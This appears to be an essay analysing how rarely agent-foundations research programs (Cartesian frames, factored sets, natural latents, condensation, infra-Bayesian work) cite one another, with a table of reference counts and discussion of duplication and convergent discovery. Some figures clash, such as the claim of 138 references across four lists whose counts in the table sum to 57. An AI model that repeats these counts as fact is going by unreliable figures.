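Gillen and Chiang published their translation theorems in a forum post, so someone who checked only the reference lists of formal papers could miss the strongest link between any two of these programs. The references are still worth counting because they publicly record which works authors thought readers should know about.

### Nine papers and one cross-reference

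The table covers nine papers, including two from 2026. "Discovering Agents", by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind, comes from outside the programs but is included because it also studies how to identify agents.

A reference counts toward a paper's own program if the cited work uses the same basic definitions. Cartesian frames and factored sets count as separate programs. "Embedded Agency" and logical induction count toward neither column, because they predate the programs and several programs draw on both. Academic results such as Richens and Everitt's don't count either. The deletion test determines the kind of each cross-reference, and "unknown" means there is no count.

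| Paper | References | To its own program | To other programs | Kind of cross-reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant and colleagues, Cartesian frames (2021) | 20 | 1 | 0 | None |
| Garrabrant, factored sets (2021) | 10 | 0 | 1 | Comparison |
| Kenton and colleagues, "Discovering Agents" (2022) | Unknown | Not applicable | Unknown | Unknown |
| Garrabrant and colleagues, factored space models (2024) | 27 | 1 | 0 | None |
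| Wentworth and Lorell, natural latents (2025) | At least 5 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Eisenstat, condensation (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Appel and Kosoy, robust decisions (2025) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kosoy and Pathak, robust bandits (2026) | 81 | Unknown | 0 | None |
| Aryal and colleagues, infra-Bayesian agents (2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

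Only one of the 138 references in the four complete lists is to another program. It is Garrabrant's citation of his own earlier work on frames. If frames and factored sets were counted as a single program, there would be no references between programs.

The row for Wentworth and Lorell is one of the incomplete ones. They cite five works while setting up their problem and proving their main theorems. They cite the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, for instance, for the point that two models can make the same predictions with quite different internal structures, and Judea Pearl for the diagrams they use. They don't mention any of the other programs in that part of the paper.

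The one cross-reference is a comparison with more mathematical content than most. Besides matching frames to factored sets with two factors, Garrabrant shows how to represent one kind of subagent. Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish two kinds in their paper on frames. A *multiplicative* subagent is like one member of a team, for whom the other members' choices are part of the environment. An *additive* subagent is the original agent after it commits to fewer options, like a driver who rules out one of three roads. They prove that whenever $C$ is a subagent of $D$, we can get from $D$ to $C$ by first removing some of $D$'s options and then picking out one member of the team that remains.

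Garrabrant converts only the multiplicative kind of subagent. A team of two has one factor for each member, with a third factor for the outside world, and the team is the first two factors together. Commitment doesn't fit this pattern. The driver has two of three roads left, and a set of three options has no factor with two parts because 3 isn't divisible by 2. So even the single cross-reference in the table covers only half of the relation between agents and subagents.

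### How much a zero can tell us

Papers list nearly as few entries from their own program as from other programs. The whole paper on frames depends on Garrabrant's earlier posts, but he and his co-authors cite them in a single entry. The paper on factored space models depends just as heavily on the 2021 paper and also cites it once. A program could therefore rely completely on another's results and add only one entry to its reference list, so a zero in the fourth column is only one less than the count that complete reliance could produce.

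The other references in each paper depend mostly on its intended audience. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote for philosophers in their paper on frames, and only two of its 20 references concern AI: Garrabrant's own posts and an article by Iason Gabriel on values and alignment. The paper on factored space models is written for causality researchers. Six of its 27 references are on causal abstraction, an academic theory that relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one, and none is on natural abstractions.

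Garrabrant and colleagues also report that Magdalena Wache wrote most of their paper and connected it to the existing literature. The omission may therefore reflect her view of what readers needed, rather than what Garrabrant or Leon Lang thought of Wentworth's work.

Garrabrant had no rule against citing forum posts in 2021, though such a rule would explain some other omissions. Three of the ten references in his paper on factored sets are to posts on LessWrong, where Wentworth had been writing about abstraction since 2020. At the end of the paper, in a passage he calls vague and rough, Garrabrant asks when a simple structure $Y$ is a good abstraction of a complicated structure $X$. He suggests that $Y$ should screen off $X$ from everything the agent cares about. This is close to Wentworth's requirement that a summary keep whatever is relevant to things far away, but Garrabrant doesn't cite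 anyone for it.

Garrabrant may have known Wentworth's work even though he didn't cite it. The paper on frames doesn't cite factored sets either, and he obviously knew about those. He had given a talk on them four months earlier, and the paper on them came out in the same month as the one on frames.

The sample is also small and chosen by hand, and Garrabrant is the first author of three of the four papers with complete counts. A full count for Eisenstat's paper could change the result, since he has said that its motivation resembles that of natural latents. Leaving out forum posts removes most of the important links, including Appel's 2021 extension of factored sets, Garrabrant's 2022 restatement of Critch's boundaries, Demski's 2023 retraction, and Gillen and Chiang's theorems.

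### One heading for three theories

Shallow Review lists natural latents, condensation and factored space models among the outputs of a single research agenda, "Natural abstractions", so someone who started from that survey would expect far more cross-references than the papers contain. According to the survey, the agenda aims for a theory of how minds learn concepts, how concepts organise what a system understands, and how one collection of concepts can translate into another. The practical hope is to find the concepts inside an AI system, then use them to check whether the system is safe or to replace its goals with its users' values.

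Natural latents and condensation fit this description well, and factored space models fit it more loosely. Garrabrant and colleagues say they are interested in applying their ideas to the insides of neural networks, but they don't develop this in the paper. Their theorem is about which variables are independent and doesn't involve anyone who learns concepts.

The heading also covers academic work from outside these programs, such as a paper by Minyoung Huh and colleagues on whether different neural networks come to represent the world in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell cite that paper as evidence that such convergence happens. They do not cite the work on factored space models, although they are much more likely to have met the people who developed it.

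Demski's grouping is narrower than the survey's and more informative. In *Condensation*, he writes that the goals and methods of Eisenstat's theory resemble those of natural latents, since both are meant to explain how to choose latent variables. A few months later, Gillen and Chiang found a theorem linking the two. Nobody has published a similar theorem linking factored space models to either of them. The survey puts all three under one heading, but so far results have been shown to carry over only between Eisenstat's theory and natural latents.

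### Duplicated effort

Several groups may be doing the same work without using one another's results, which could explain the gap between the survey and the reference lists. The strongest evidence is that the exact version of the uniqueness theorem for natural latents turned out to be a special case of the uniqueness theorem for condensation. Duplication would also waste researchers' time in a field that has few of them. Shallow Review estimates that between one and ten full-time equivalents work on the whole natural abstractions agenda.

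But natural latents came first, and a later theorem that contains an earlier one as a special case is ordinary progress in mathematics.

Garrabrant's remark about abstraction overlaps with Wentworth's work but doesn't go as far. By Garrabrant's condition, $X$ is a good abstraction of itself, because any structure screens itself off from everything else. Wentworth and Lorell's two conditions exclude this kind of answer. Wentworth and Lorell show that a natural latent is both the smallest variable that makes the observations independent and the largest that each observation determines on its own. Garrabrant had nothing comparable in 2021 and wasn't trying to develop it.

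Most of the other results have no counterpart. For example, no other program has anything like Kosoy's regret bounds. The clearest duplication may be with academic computer science, where Mio and colleagues had independently found much the same structure as Kosoy and Appel, as Dalrymple noticed. On this evidence, duplication is a real but fairly minor problem, less serious than the reference lists suggest.

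### Separate arrival as evidence

The same overlap can also seem encouraging, because if several people reach similar ideas by different routes, perhaps the ideas are right. Critch comes closest to saying this, since he welcomed how similar his diagram of a boundary was to the one in a book on active inference.

Wentworth and Lorell make the same kind of argument about minds in general. They point out that babies can learn a new word from a few examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before hearing it. Engineers can also graft parts of one neural network onto another or merge two networks. Wentworth and Lorell take these facts as evidence that different minds converge on the same concepts by default. If babies and neural networks do, mathematicians should too.

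When groups adopt the same definition, how strongly this supports the definition depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose we start 50% confident that a definition is the right one, and that a group working alone would adopt it 60% of the time if it is right and 20% of the time if it isn't. One group adopting it should raise our confidence to 75% (odds of 3 to 1), and a second group adopting it independently should raise it to 90% (9 to 1). But if the second group got the idea from the first, we should stay at 75%. If both groups took it from a textbook and would have done so whether or not it was right, we should stay at 50%.

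The programs look more like the last two cases. Screening off is textbook material. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eisenstat with early ideas and examples that grew into factored space models, and with helping Garrabrant work them out. So when condensation and factored spaces seem to support the same conclusion, Eisenstat's work can't count as independent evidence for it. He also knew about natural latents. The zeros in the table don't show that the programs are independent, because people can influence one another without citing one another.

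Agreement from academic researchers is better evidence. Friston's work on Markov blankets originated in neuroscience, and Richens and Everitt reached a conclusion much like those Wentworth was looking for without using his theorems. Even so, agreement may show only that people have found the same idea, which could still be wrong. For example, the three xor bits have neither a strong natural latent nor a perfect condensation. If that is a defect, both theories have it, and being able to translate between them is no reason to trust either one more.

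### Links through people

The programs may be linked in ways their reference lists don't show, and the acknowledgements support this. Garrabrant thanks eight people for their comments on the paper about factored sets. Three of them, Appel, Critch and Eisenstat, founded or co-founded other programs, although Critch and Eisenstat did so later. By comparison, one in ten of the paper's references is to another program. The paper on frames has no references to other programs, but in it Garrabrant and colleagues thank the same three people, along with Demski and Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*.

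Demski's own career is a good example. He co-wrote "Embedded Agency", commented on the paper about frames, changed his mind in public about boundaries and then wrote the best-known introduction to condensation. (Few readers would have pieced this together from anyone's bibliography.)

We can date the results of two of these contacts: Appel's extension of factored sets in 2021 and Demski's retraction in 2023. Both support the view that people connect the programs, although the first left infra-Bayesianism unchanged and the second needed only textbook probability.

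Lang reviewed natural abstractions in 2023 and co-wrote the paper on factored space models in 2024, but this is only limited evidence of a connection between the two. According to the 2024 paper's statement of contributions, his main role was to develop the exposition of the proof. The paper shows no sign that he brought any of Wentworth's mathematics to it.

The most important counterexample is the translation between natural latents and condensation. Eisenstat and Demski knew both theories well, but neither published a proof. Gillen and Chiang, who had founded neither program, worked it out during a residency. People who move between programs seem to be good at spotting mistakes and resemblances, but turning this resemblance into a theorem took somebody with a few months to work on it.

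### Too young to build on

The last explanation is that it's too early for the programs to build on one another. A program has to settle its definitions before others can safely use them, and authors often say that theirs aren't settled. Garrabrant and colleagues end their paper on frames by listing what is missing, including probabilities over the environment's options and a theory of utility. In the paper on factored sets, Garrabrant lists three competing ways to define orthogonality for infinite sets and warns that some of his suggestions will probably be dead ends.

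The timing of Gillen and Chiang's theorems fits this explanation well. By 5 September 2025, the date of Wentworth and Lorell's paper, both theories had precise statements with error bounds. The translation connecting them followed less than six months later, on 4 March 2026.

The programs' youth explains less well why the older ones haven't built on each other. Kosoy's regret bounds from 2024 to 2026 build on one another, and so do Mayer's extensions of factored sets. Both programs have been old enough to build on their own work for some time, so their youth can't be the whole reason.

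Kosoy's ambidistributions supply the probabilities requested in the paper on frames. She noticed the connection, but as far as the published record shows, nobody has followed it up.

The similarity of the definitions may matter more than their age. Natural latents and condensation both start from a list of variables with a joint probability distribution and measure error in bits, so Gillen and Chiang could compare them almost term by term. A Cartesian frame has no probabilities, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis has a set of distributions. To connect those two, someone would first have to decide what a frame's theorems should mean when the agent doesn't know which distribution is true.
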